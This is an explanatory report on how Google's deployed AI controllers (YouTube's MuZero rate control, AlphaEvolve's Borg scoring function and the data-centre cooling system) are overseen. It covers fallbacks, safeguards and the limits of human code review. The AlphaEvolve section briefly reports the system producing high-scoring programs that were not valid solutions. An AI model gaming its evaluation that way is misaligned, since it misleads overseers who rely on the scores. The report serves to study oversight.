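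The difference could affect the results, because the network in the paper learned how libvpx responds to each QP, and the chip's encoder works differently. In an early benchmark, it needed 18 per cent more bits than libvpx to reach the same PSNR in VP9, although later changes to its rate control closed the gap.

Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (June 2023) reported that MuZero was now also helping to decide how the encoder groups frames and which frames it uses as references. These choices determine, for example, where a new key frame goes and how many frames depend on it. The company reported further savings but gave no figure.

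### Its status in 2025 and 2026

Google has published no new results for the controller since then. An undated Google DeepMind page, still online in July 2026, describes MuZero in the present tense as helping to compress YouTube videos. It doesn't give the share of traffic or the current saving. The controller is probably still in use, but a company may leave such a page unchanged long after replacing the system it describes.

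Public software offers at best indirect evidence about YouTube's use of MuZero. Debian's copy of *vpx_ext_ratectrl.h*, a file from a recent release of libvpx, defines an interface that lets an outside program choose QPs and frame groups, the same two kinds of decision that Google DeepMind described in 2023. Source code from AOMedia, the industry group behind the newer AV1 format, includes a similar interface in the AV1 encoder library. Neither file mentions MuZero or shows what YouTube runs.

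Newer formats may also make a VP9 controller less important. YouTube plans to start streaming in AV2, the successor to AV1, in early 2027. Mirchandani (2026) reports in *YouTube's next big upgrade could make videos use 30% less data* that AV2 compresses about 30 per cent better than AV1. A network trained on VP9 would probably need retraining for either format, because the same QP would have different effects, though Mandhane and colleagues expect their training method to carry over.

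### How much damage a bad QP can do

The controller can only choose from 256 valid settings. The VP9 standard fixes how a device decodes the video, so a badly chosen QP still produces a video that plays. If the QP is too high, the frame looks blurred or blocky, and so may the frames predicted from it. If the QP is too low, the frame uses more data than it needs and may leave too little for later frames. The controller cannot change the uploaded file, delete a video or affect what YouTube recommends.

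YouTube's encoding also limits how far an error can spread. The system splits each video into chunks, encodes them in parallel and joins the results. Frames refer only to other frames in the same chunk, so a blurred reference frame can affect a few seconds of video at most. This helps with isolated mistakes, but if the network handles a whole type of video badly, it may repeat the mistake in every chunk of every such video.

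Gu told Fortune that MuZero struggled with slideshows. The controller often gave more bits to the brief transitions between slides, because those frames contain the most movement, and too few to the slides, which are what viewers look at. A score like PSNR compares pixels without considering which frames matter to viewers, so a controller can score well and still make this mistake.

YouTube's engineers fixed the problem with hard-coded rules for slideshows, which corrected the controller's behaviour on one kind of video without retraining it. Such rules work only for failures that someone has already noticed and can describe well enough for a program to recognise. Kahn does not report how the engineers found the problem, or whether they found it before or after launch.

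### Falling back on the default controller

libvpx still contains its conventional rate control, which offers an obvious way back. In the public interface, an outside program can return −1 instead of a QP, and the encoder then uses its default choice for that frame. The interface also has a mode that leaves every decision to libvpx.

The −1 option helps only if some program detects that the network's output is unreliable. If the network picks a QP of 200 for a frame that needs 60, the encoder uses 200. The encoder also does not always fall back to its default when something fails. In a copy of the libvpx source code published by Mozilla, an error in the outside program's choice of frame group makes the encoder report an error rather than switch automatically to its own choice.

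An earlier version of the interface, from the WebM project (2020), which maintains libvpx, also let the outside program set a maximum size for a frame. If the frame came out larger, the encoder would compress it again. The current version no longer includes this setting, which in any case would not have caught frames that used too few bits.

The same teams had also worked on correcting a network while it runs. Mao, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Rate Control for Video Encoding using Imitation Learning*, trained an earlier VP9 controller to copy good QP choices found by a slower search, and added a correction based on feedback from the encoding so far. Such a correction could bring the bitrate back towards the target after the network chose poor QP values for a scene. A patent by several of the same researchers, *Rate control machine learning models with feedback control for video encoding*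 (Fougner, Gu and colleagues), covers a similar combination.

None of these features is a documented safeguard on YouTube. The public software makes it easy to return to the default controller, but Google has not said when YouTube would switch back, or whether its production system includes a size limit or a feedback correction.

### What YouTube's pipeline checks

Google has published more about how YouTube catches faults in encoding hardware. Jeff Calow, the engineer who led the VCU project, said in an interview with YouTube that users upload more than 500 hours of video a minute. The system encodes each video in several resolutions and formats and may spread its chunks over hundreds of chips, so a single faulty chip can damage many videos.

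Ranganathan and colleagues describe several precautions. Before a program starts work on a chip, it encodes a few short test videos and compares the results with known correct ones. If a job fails, the system retries it on another chip or in software. The finished video must be as long as the original. The system also records which chip processed each chunk, so engineers can trace damaged videos to a common source. Ranganathan and colleagues acknowledge that some bad chunks still reach viewers, as they did when YouTube encoded on ordinary processors.

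A poorly chosen QP would probably pass all these checks, because they test for broken hardware and do not measure picture quality. The chip would still work correctly, the job would finish, the video would be the right length and every frame would decode, but the picture would be worse than it should be.

Google can test picture quality before a change goes live. While designing the VCU, engineers simulated the chip on a large internal collection of users' videos, which took about a week. The first results had severe quality problems, which the team fixed by improving software such as the rate control. A new rate controller could go through the same test, and YouTube probably did something similar before launching one on most of its videos. Neither company has described the tests that the MuZero controller had to pass.

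YouTube could also check quality during encoding. The encoder has both the original frame and the compressed one, so it can calculate the PSNR automatically, and MuZero-RC already receives this figure for earlier frames. A program could send any chunk with an unusually low score back to the default controller before viewers see it. This would catch large errors but could easily miss the slideshow problem, where the pixel scores may be acceptable. No public source describes such a check on YouTube.

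### Encoding a video again

Switching back to the default controller would affect only new encodings. Videos the network had already compressed would keep their QPs until YouTube encoded them again, and fixing a damaged video would require a better copy to encode from.

Two company statements, made 13 years apart, suggest that YouTube keeps the original files. Hawkins (2012), in *Your YouTube original videos now available in Google Takeout*, told users that Google's download service would return exactly the files they had uploaded. In October 2025, YouTube's *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens* promised that original files would be "kept intact" when the company used AI to increase a video's resolution. These statements concern downloads and upscaling, and they do not guarantee that YouTube keeps every original forever.

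The pipeline can also re-encode a video long after its upload. YouTube spends more computing time on popular videos to make their files smaller, and Ranganathan and colleagues note that an old video may need reprocessing if it becomes popular. Re-encoding could also replace a badly compressed version, although Google has not reported using it to correct the MuZero controller's mistakes.

Engineers would first have to find the affected videos. They can look up the chunks that a faulty chip processed, but to find those affected by a faulty network, they would need a record of which controller version chose the QPs for each chunk, and no public source mentions one. They could repair the most-watched videos first, because a small fraction of YouTube's videos accounts for most of the watch time.

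## Scheduling in Google's data centres by network and by code

A program called Borg decides which machine in Google's data centres runs each piece of work. Google DeepMind has tried two ways of improving those decisions. In trials announced in 2023, it trained AlphaZero to make them. It later used the language models in its AlphaEvolve system to write a scoring function of a few lines that engineers can read.

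### How Borg places a task

*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes how Borg manages machines in groups called cells, with a median size of about 10,000 machines. Gmail, Google Docs and web search run on it, alongside background jobs that can wait. Each job has one or more tasks, and its owner states how much processor capacity and memory each task needs. Some cells receive more than 10,000 tasks a minute, so nobody could approve each task's placement on a machine.

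Borg chooses a machine in two steps. *Feasibility checking* finds machines that meet the task's requirements and have enough room. *Scoring* then ranks those machines, and the task goes to the best one.

The ranking matters because poor placement can leave *stranded* resources, which no task can use because the machine has run out of another resource. Suppose two machines each have 32 processor cores and 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Eight tasks need 4 cores and 8 GB each, and another eight need 4 cores and 24 GB each. If Borg puts all the 8 GB tasks on one machine, they use all 32 cores and leave 64 GB of memory free. The other machine has room for only five of the 24 GB tasks, which leave 12 cores and 8 GB free. The other three have to wait, although the two machines together have enough free cores and memory for them. With four tasks of each kind on each machine, all sixteen fit exactly.

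Google's engineers had worked on this problem for years. Borg's original score spread tasks across all the machines, which left room for sudden increases in load but made it hard to place large tasks. The opposite approach, *best fit*, fills each machine as tightly as possible. This leaves some machines empty for large tasks but causes trouble when a task needs more than its owner estimated. By 2015 Borg used a hand-written compromise that reduced stranding and packed tasks 3 to 5 per cent more efficiently than best fit.

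### The AlphaZero trials

Placing tasks on machines resembles a game because each placement limits later ones. A small task on an empty machine may leave no room for a large task that arrives a minute later. Google DeepMind argued in June 2023 that Borg's single set of hand-written rules could not suit every mix of work. AlphaZero learned to recognise patterns in the incoming tasks and to predict which decisions would work best in the long term.

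In what the company called "experimental trials", AlphaZero reduced the proportion of underused hardware by up to 19 per cent. That figure is relative to the underused share, so if 10 per cent of a data centre's hardware were underused, the reduction would bring that down to 8.1 per cent and free 1.9 per cent of the total. The 19 per cent was the best result, and the company gave no average. It also did not explain how it measured underuse, how many machines the trials covered, or whether AlphaZero placed real tasks or simulated ones.

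No public source shows that AlphaZero went on to schedule work in production. Later evidence suggests that it did not, at least as Borg's main scoring method. AlphaEvolve started from the scoring function that Borg was using at the time, and both that function and its replacement were ordinary code.

### How AlphaEvolve writes a program

AlphaEvolve, which also found the 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices, combines language models with an evolutionary search that repeatedly changes programs and builds on the better ones (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It is not a game-playing search agent, as it does not look ahead through a tree of moves and has no policy network trained by self-play.

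An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs any candidate and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and asks a language model to suggest a change.
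3. It applies the change, runs the new program through the evaluation function, and adds the program and its score to the database.

The database favours programs with high scores but keeps some variety, so the search does not settle too early on one idea. To save time, AlphaEvolve can try each candidate on small tests first and drop the weak ones. In the 2025 version, a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced most suggestions, and the slower and more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro added occasional better ones. An early version of the system found the Borg function, so some of these details may have differed then.

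AlphaEvolve's search depends heavily on the evaluation function, as AlphaTensor's did on its reward. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how experts use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that the experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state. Until they stated these constraints, the system could produce high-scoring programs that were not valid solutions.

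### The scoring function

For each feasible machine, the function calculates

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the task's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and m is the same fraction for memory. A higher score is better. The published code calls these fractions "residuals", which is misleading, because they measure what the task would use and not what it would leave.

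The last two terms deal with stranding. Their sum is smallest, at 2, when c and m are equal, meaning the task would use the same share of the machine's free processors as of its free memory. The more the two shares differ, the lower the score. The first two terms lower the score of machines with little room to spare.

The table shows the scores of four machines for a task that needs 4 cores and 24 GB.

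| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 48 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 |
| B | 8 | 96 GB | 0.5 | 0.25 | −3.25 |
| C | 16 | 96 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.50 |
| D | 4 | 24 GB | 1 | 1 | −4.00 |

Machine A ranks above B because the task would leave B with even more memory per free core than it has now. C ranks above A because it is equally well balanced and has more room.

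Machine D comes last, although it is the best choice on packing alone because the task would fill it exactly. If the task goes to C, C has 12 cores and 72 GB left and D has 4 cores and 24 GB. Any later tasks that fit into those two spaces would also fit on an untouched C, but a task that needs 16 cores and 96 GB would fit only on an untouched C.

The function may still be sound. Borg combines its score with other criteria, exact fits may be rare, and leaving room on a machine is useful because tasks sometimes need more than expected. Novikov and colleagues do not explain why the formula works well. They describe it as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, so it might do worse elsewhere, or at Google if the mix of work changed.

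### From simulation to every data centre

Google scored candidate functions in a simulator of its data centres, using historical snapshots of workloads and machines. The researchers then tested the chosen function on more recent data that AlphaEvolve had not used. The function did better than the one in production, so they deployed it across Google's whole fleet of machines.

Novikov and colleagues do not name the simulator, but Google has long had a suitable one. Verma and colleagues could not experiment on live production cells, so they used Fauxmaster, which contains a complete copy of Borg's central control program and simulates the machines. They compared scheduling policies by removing machines from a simulated cell until its work no longer fitted. A policy that needs fewer machines for the same work saves money.

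After the rollout, measurements across the fleet showed that the new function recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise have been stranded. In a cell of 10,000 identical machines, that would be about 70. By May 2025 the function had been in production for more than a year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

The 0.7 per cent figure is more useful than AlphaZero's 19 per cent because it is an average from production. The two are not directly comparable, since the first is a share of all computing resources and the second is a reduction in the underused part. Novikov and colleagues say that the production measurements confirmed the simulation, but they do not describe how they separated the function's effect from ordinary changes in workload, which could easily exceed 0.7 per cent. They also do not mention a staged rollout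 or a result that would have led them to withdraw the function.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year after its announcement, gives no newer figure for Borg. It describes AlphaEvolve as a core part of Google's infrastructure and lists other results, such as improved rules for reorganising stored data in Spanner, Google's distributed database. These reduced the amount of data written to storage, relative to the amount requested, by 20 per cent. The report mentions no failures, as one would expect of a company's announcement of its successes.

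### Why Google chose code

Novikov and colleagues write that they chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes AlphaZero, partly because its code performed better. They add that engineers can interpret the code, debug it, predict its behaviour and deploy it easily, which they consider essential for a system as important as Borg. They give no figures for the comparison and do not say whether the alternative was AlphaZero.

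Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science work and co-wrote the paper, put more weight on debugging in the Sequoia Capital interview *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*. He said that a reinforcement learning agent might give better results on this kind of problem, but a neural network would then decide which work goes to which computer, and "if something breaks, then you don't know how you debug this thing". He said engineers would prefer a piece of code. His remark about better results was hypothetical, so it does not contradict the paper, but it suggests that Google might have chosen code even if a network had packed tasks slightly better.

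Google uses machine learning for some placement decisions. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes an algorithm in Borg that predicts how long virtual machines will run. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. The algorithm adds these predictions to an existing scoring function to group virtual machines that should finish at about the same time, so that whole physical machines become free.

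*LAVA* (2024), a paper by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, warns that a wrong prediction of how long a virtual machine will run may tie up an entire physical machine, and that such mistakes can accumulate. The algorithm therefore updates its predictions as time passes. In one example, it first predicts that a virtual machine will run for 0.2 days. If the virtual machine is still running after a day, the algorithm predicts that it will run for another four days.

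This arrangement is easier to check than a network that chooses the machine itself, because engineers can compare each predicted lifetime with the actual one. Judging a network's choice of machine is much harder, because nobody knows what would have happened if the task had gone elsewhere.

### Code that people review once

The Borg function falls between the two kinds of deployment. AlphaEvolve produced it offline, and Borg does not use a language model to place tasks, but the function makes live decisions without a person approving each one.

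Unlike a sorted list, a placement has no single correct answer that a test can check. Its quality depends on tasks that have not yet arrived, so reviewers can establish before launch what the function calculates, but not whether each future choice will be good.

The function ranks only machines that have already passed Borg's feasibility check, so it cannot send a task to a machine that is too small or lacks a required feature. Novikov and colleagues therefore call its decisions "effectively correct by construction". "Correct" here means only that the task can run on the chosen machine, and a bad ranking could still waste capacity or leave large tasks waiting.

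Google uses another AlphaEvolve rule, with a similar limit, to choose how to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces when it trains its Gemini language models. Any division gives the same mathematical result, so a bad choice only slows the computation. AlphaEvolve developed the rule on half of a collection of real matrix sizes, and the researchers tested it on the other half. The rule made the multiplications 23 per cent faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent.

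### What engineers can do with a function and with a network

An engineer can calculate any of the function's scores by hand and see which term caused a surprising result. Engineers can also read the code to find cases that tests might miss. For example, the published version would divide by zero if a task requested no memory. Borg may prevent this elsewhere, but a reviewer would know to check. Engineers can rarely learn this much from reading a network's weights.

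The function is also easier to test. Its score depends on only two fractions, so 10,000 calculations would cover every combination of whole percentages from 1 to 100. Novikov and colleagues show the whole function in one coloured chart. A network that took in the state of thousands of machines would have far too many possible inputs for such a chart. Engineers could still run it in the same simulator as the function, and that test would measure total capacity equally well.

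The function and a network differ more in how engineers can edit them. If engineers wanted exact fits to rank first, they could add one line to the function and leave the rest unchanged. To change a network's behaviour, they would have to retrain it, which might alter other decisions, or add a separate rule, as YouTube's engineers did for slideshows. After changing either the function or the network, they would need to run the simulations again, because even a small edit can change where thousands of tasks go.

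Removing the method is about equally simple in both cases if the old scoring function is still available. But Borg generally leaves running tasks where they are, so restoring the old function would at first affect only new placements. Long-running services would stay on their current machines until they stopped or restarted.

### Predicting the effect on a whole cluster

An engineer can read the code and predict one ranking from known inputs, but not how a cell will look after a day of placements, because every placement changes the free capacity used in later scores. In the example above, sending one small task to machine C could leave too little room for a much larger one. Whether this matters depends on which tasks arrive next, how long they run and what other machines are free.

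Borg's scheduler adds further uncertainty. To save time, it examines machines in random order until it has found enough feasible ones, then picks the best of those, so the same task could go to different machines on different runs. Verma and colleagues ran each simulated experiment 11 times per cell with different random numbers, and took a result near the high end of the range to be reasonably sure that the work would fit.

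A simulation based on past workloads also cannot show how people will react to a new rule. Verma and colleagues found that some owners of background jobs requested very little processor capacity so that Borg could place their tasks easily, then tried to use any spare capacity. If a new scoring function made a different kind of request easier to place, owners might change their requests, and the past workloads would no longer represent what Borg receives.

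A good average can also hide poor results in some cases. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, had language models write rules for several computing tasks. In one, a rule had to accept or reject requests for limited space on a graphics processor without knowing how many more would come. Rules developed for the best average result beat first-come, first-served by about 30 per cent on average, but did worse on 7.5 per cent of request streams. On the worst 5 per cent of streams, they fell short of first-come, first-served by an average of 9.2 per cent of its average value.

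The rules rejected low-value requests to keep space for better ones, which wasted that space when a stream ended early. The readable code helped the researchers explain the failure, but they had to run the rules on new streams to measure how often it occurred.

Their results were more encouraging for a task closer to Borg's, packing virtual machines onto as few physical ones as possible, which they tested on records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Even on the worst 5 per cent of workloads, rules developed for the best average result beat the existing method by an average of 3.9 per cent. When the researchers instead told the system to improve the worst 5 per cent of differences from the existing method, that figure rose to 4.9 per cent, and the overall average also improved. In a separate packing problem with artificial workloads, however, none of their rules passed a statistical test for improvement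 in the worst cases.

Google could make the same comparison for Borg by running the old and new functions on the same snapshots and examining the cells where the new one did worst. Karimi and colleagues caution that such a result holds only for the kind of workload tested, so engineers would have to repeat the comparison as the workload changed. Google may already do this, but it has published only the average saving of 0.7 per cent, which could include cells where the new function packs tasks worse than the old one.

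## What human review catches and where it cannot be applied

Engineers use "review" for several kinds of check that give very different assurance. A proof or an exhaustive test covers every possible input, even if the person running it is tired or careless, but it checks only one property. For example, rounding can make the results of AlphaTensor's formulas inaccurate even though the formulas all pass the tensor check.

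Reading the code gives less certainty but can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. One of LLVM's reviewers noticed that AlphaDev's patch copied comparators, a problem the existing tests had missed. Nobody can read a network's weights this way, so engineers usually decide whether to launch a trained policy based on its scores on sample cases.

A person can also approve each decision before it takes effect. This is the most direct form of human control, but it requires review for as long as the system makes decisions.

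### Why nobody can approve each frame

People upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. At thirty frames a second, that adds 900,000 frames every second, and each needs a QP. If a person took five seconds to approve each QP, YouTube would need 4.5 million people working at any moment to cover just one version of each video.

Hiring more people would not remove the delay. MuZero-RC chooses each QP using the size and quality of the frames it has already encoded, so people would have to approve the choices in order. Approving a five-second clip of 150 frames would take twelve and a half minutes. Approvers also could not tell from one frame whether a QP of 92 is better than 97, because that depends on how many bits the later frames will need.

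Human reviewers of such a system therefore have to examine its policy rather than its individual decisions. Test results measure a policy's average performance well but can miss or obscure rare failures. Suppose a controller spoils one clip in 3,000. The published experiment used 3,062 test clips. Even if they were a random sample of YouTube's videos, there would be a 36 per cent chance that none showed the fault. If one did, its low score would barely change the average, so engineers would have to look at the worst results separately.

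Borg also makes too many decisions for people to approve, but engineers can read its scoring function as well as test it.

### What reviewers find when they read code

Most of what reviewers find does not affect what a program does. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 findings from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. A finding was anything the review team agreed fell short of good quality. About 75 per cent of the findings were problems that made the code harder to understand or change, such as unclear names or duplicated passages. Later studies give roughly the same share, according to *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026).

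In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird compared what programmers at Microsoft wanted from review with what they got. Of 873 programmers who answered a survey in 2012, 44 per cent gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. The researchers sorted 570 comments from 200 review discussions. Only 78 comments, or 14 per cent, were about defects, and most of those pointed out simple logic errors, such as a wrong condition. More than twice as many comments suggested tidier or more readable code.

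These percentages do not show how many defects the reviewers missed. A reviewer who makes six comments about naming and one about a bug may have found the only bug. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an earlier estimate that reviews catch 60 per cent of a product's defects. Reviews could catch that many even if only a small share of the comments were about defects.

Bacchelli and Bird's interviews suggest that deep problems seldom come up because reviewers struggle to understand the changes. Reviewers found it hardest to understand what a change was for, and programmers rated finding defects as the task that needed the most understanding. In the survey, 91 per cent said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82 per cent said people who knew the files gave different feedback, usually more detailed and insightful. The comparator problem in AlphaDev's patch fits this pattern, since the reviewer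 who noticed it was familiar with libc++.

### Size, speed and order

Reviewers find fewer defects per line when they have more to read. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises ten months at Cisco, during which 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. They found sharply fewer defects per thousand lines when a change had more than 200 lines, and also found fewer when they read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. The article recommends reviewing at most 400 lines at a time, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes.

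The company that sold Cisco its review software ran the study and did not assign the changes or reading speeds at random. Large changes may contain long, simple passages with few defects, and reviewers may skim code because it looks safe. The exact thresholds are therefore less reliable than the general pattern.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, 371 and 246, from a training method in which developers review their own work. Reading speed mattered even after allowing for differences in developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code, so even careful reading could leave nearly half in place.

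The order of the files also affects review. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 developers to review a change with five short files, without telling them that two contained bugs. In one, a shop's customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have received 10 per cent off, but the program tested whether the level was greater than 2, so level 2 customers got no discount. The other bug was a missing instruction that made the program calculate the wrong shipping cost for Britain.

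The researchers randomly assigned which of the two bugs went in the first file and which in the last. Developers had 64 per cent lower odds of finding the discount bug when it came last. If half would have found it in the first file, only about a quarter would have found it in the last. Position made no clear difference for the shipping bug. The change had only about 250 lines, within the limit recommended after the Cisco study, so reviewers' attention can fade even in a fairly small change.

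AlphaDev's sorting routines were easy to review by these standards, but most software is longer and has no exhaustive test.

### Approving what a machine recommends

A reviewer's approval may mean very little. In studies summarised in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, 64.7 per cent of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) received no comments, and in 18 per cent the review amounted to "looks good to me". Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but the record doesn't show which.

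People also tend to trust a computer's advice, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had none. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them. Some also followed wrong advice from the aid when it contradicted their training and instruments they knew to be reliable.

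Expertise makes reviewers less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but it does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists did so 80 and 20 per cent of the time. The radiologists made the final decision in every case, so each suggestion had formally passed human review.

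The evidence on human review of AI-written code is mixed. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), most pull requests from AI agents receive no review, and studies have found people judging AI code by whether it reads well or passes its tests. Reviewers who do engage with AI code may work harder. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers needed 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

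AI can also write the review comments. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes a company where developers marked 73.8 per cent of an AI reviewer's comments as resolved. The tool helped them find bugs, but some of its comments were wrong or irrelevant. The average time to close a pull request also rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. A resolved comment is not necessarily correct, since a developer may accept a harmless suggestion rather than spend time arguing.

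Holding people accountable for their decisions seems to reduce automation bias. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable checked the computer's advice more thoroughly.

### How Google removed a review gate from data-centre cooling

Google's data-centre cooling system is a documented case in which people at first approved each decision and later stopped doing so. Neural networks predicted the results of possible settings, and the system chose among them. It was not a game-derived search agent, and the published descriptions mention no self-play or tree search.

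Pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove the heat produced by a data centre's computers. In 2016 DeepMind trained a group of neural networks on past sensor readings to predict a site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the system from recommending unsafe settings. Operators reviewed the system's recommendations and carried them out themselves.

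In a live test, the system reduced cooling energy use by 40 per cent, which cut the PUE overhead (the part above 1) by 15 per cent. At a site with a PUE of 1.20, for example, the overhead would fall from 0.20 to 0.17 and total energy use by 2.5 per cent.

Operators learned from the recommendations, for example, to spread the cooling load over more equipment. But they found that following them took too much effort and supervision, as Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. The operators asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. By August 2018, a new version of the system was controlling the equipment directly in several data centres.

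The new system chose settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. A person could approve that many decisions, but not the QPs for all of YouTube's videos. The operators stopped reviewing recommendations because it was tedious, and DeepMind has not published how often they had rejected one. The more often they had caught mistakes, the more protection the automatic safeguards had to replace.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

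- The system estimates how uncertain it is about each action and discards those with low confidence.
- It checks actions against the operators' safety limits, and a local control system at the data centre checks them again.
- It monitors continuously for violations of the limits.
- If a violation occurs, it switches automatically to a neutral state.
- It makes these switches smoothly, to avoid sudden changes.
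- The cloud system and the local equipment stay in constant contact.
- Conventional rules are ready to take over.
- Operators can override the AI at any time.

People still set the limits and could stop the system, but they no longer judged each action within them. The designers also kept the limits narrow, giving up some savings for safety.

Energy use per unit of cooling was 12 per cent below its historical level when direct control began, and about 30 per cent below after nine months. The 40 per cent figure for the recommendations came from a live test and used a different measure, so the 30 per cent figure does not show that direct control saved less. Both figures come from the company. The 30 per cent figure also compares different periods, so changes in weather or equipment may account for part of it.

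### Testing a similar controller in two buildings

Later trials had a stronger design. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a similar system, conducted with Trane Technologies, which makes building controls. The system ran the cooling plants of a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

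The AI and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily for three months at each site. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Energy use was 9 per cent lower under the AI at one site and 13 per cent lower at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the 9 per cent saving to the university and the 13 per cent saving to the mixed-use building. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controllers before the trials, so the saving over an ordinary building's controls might be larger.

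Every five minutes, the AI considered about 100,000 possible combinations of settings. Several networks predicted the consequences of each, and the system kept an option only if

μ + α·σ ≤ u

where μ is the networks' average prediction for a measurement such as water temperature, σ measures how much they disagree, u is the limit and α sets how cautious to be. Suppose the limit is 45°F and α is 1. A setting with an average prediction of 44°F passes if σ is 0.8, because the total is 44.8. If σ is 1.5, the total is 45.5 and the system rejects it. Among the remaining options, it usually chose one with low predicted energy use, but it sometimes tried a more uncertain one in order to learn.

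The networks retrained every day on the latest data, so a person who approved the system on Monday had not tested the version running on Friday. Ordinary accuracy tests could also mislead, because the old controller had kept many settings constant. A network could predict energy use well while ignoring the settings, which would make it useless for choosing them. The researchers therefore wrote tests based on what cooling engineers knew. In one, they changed a chiller's temperature setting by half a degree and checked whether the predicted energy use changed by about the right amount.

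Sources disagree about how to classify these systems. Luo and colleagues call theirs reinforcement learning and say its core method is similar to the one used in Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts the control of the two buildings as reinforcement learning but not that of the data centres, because it found no public primary source showing that the data centres' controller was more than predictive control. Reinforcement learning and predictive control are not sharply separated, and Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018), in *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*, use both terms for a system that regulated air on a data centre's server floor.

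### More work than reviewers can read

The cooling operators received a steady flow of recommendations, while reviewers of software and research have a growing amount to check. OpenAI's coding agent Codex opened more than 400,000 pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub in its first two months, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also found that, in leading open-source AI projects, output had risen while human review comments per line had fallen, and that code from automated accounts received far fewer comments per line still.

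Fewer comments per line could mean that automatic tools now catch the trivial mistakes, or that people are reading less. To find out, Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without help from AI. Work on it would stop if they could not. This would test whether anyone understood the work, which approval alone does not show.

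*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues instead that coding agents make human inspection unnecessary. One reason it gives is that human reviewers are not very good at finding defects. The Microsoft and Cisco results support this point, but they do not show that an AI reviewer would notice the problems people miss. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviews also spread knowledge of the code among the people who maintain it.

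In January 2026 the LLVM project adopted a policy on AI-assisted contributions to protect its reviewers' time, after what LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* calls an increase in "nuisance contributions" during 2025. The policy allows any tool but requires a "human in the loop". Contributors must read and review everything a language model has written before they ask anyone else to. They are fully accountable for it, must label substantial AI-generated content and should be able to answer questions about it. The earlier proposal, *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, stated more bluntly that no contributor should ever have to say "I don't know, an LLM did it".

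LLVM bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, and AI reviewers that post comments nobody has checked. The one exception is a program that maintains certain build files. Contributors may not use AI to fix problems labelled as good first tasks, because those exist to help newcomers learn. LLVM calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes more effort than the contribution is worth to the project. Maintainers can ask for a better justification, and moderators can close the discussion if the contributor doesn't provide one.

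AlphaDev's patch would probably have met these conditions, since Marco Gelmi disclosed its origin and answered the reviewers' questions. The policy's examples of valuable contributions also include a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks compiler optimisations. A proof that a program can check saves reviewers time, as the tensor check does.

Theoretical computer scientists have a similar problem with papers. The organisers of STOC, one of the field's main conferences, believe that AI now lets people make progress on important problems without understanding them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* sets out rules for 2027 that limit each author to five submissions and make submissions public, with their authors named. Authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose it.

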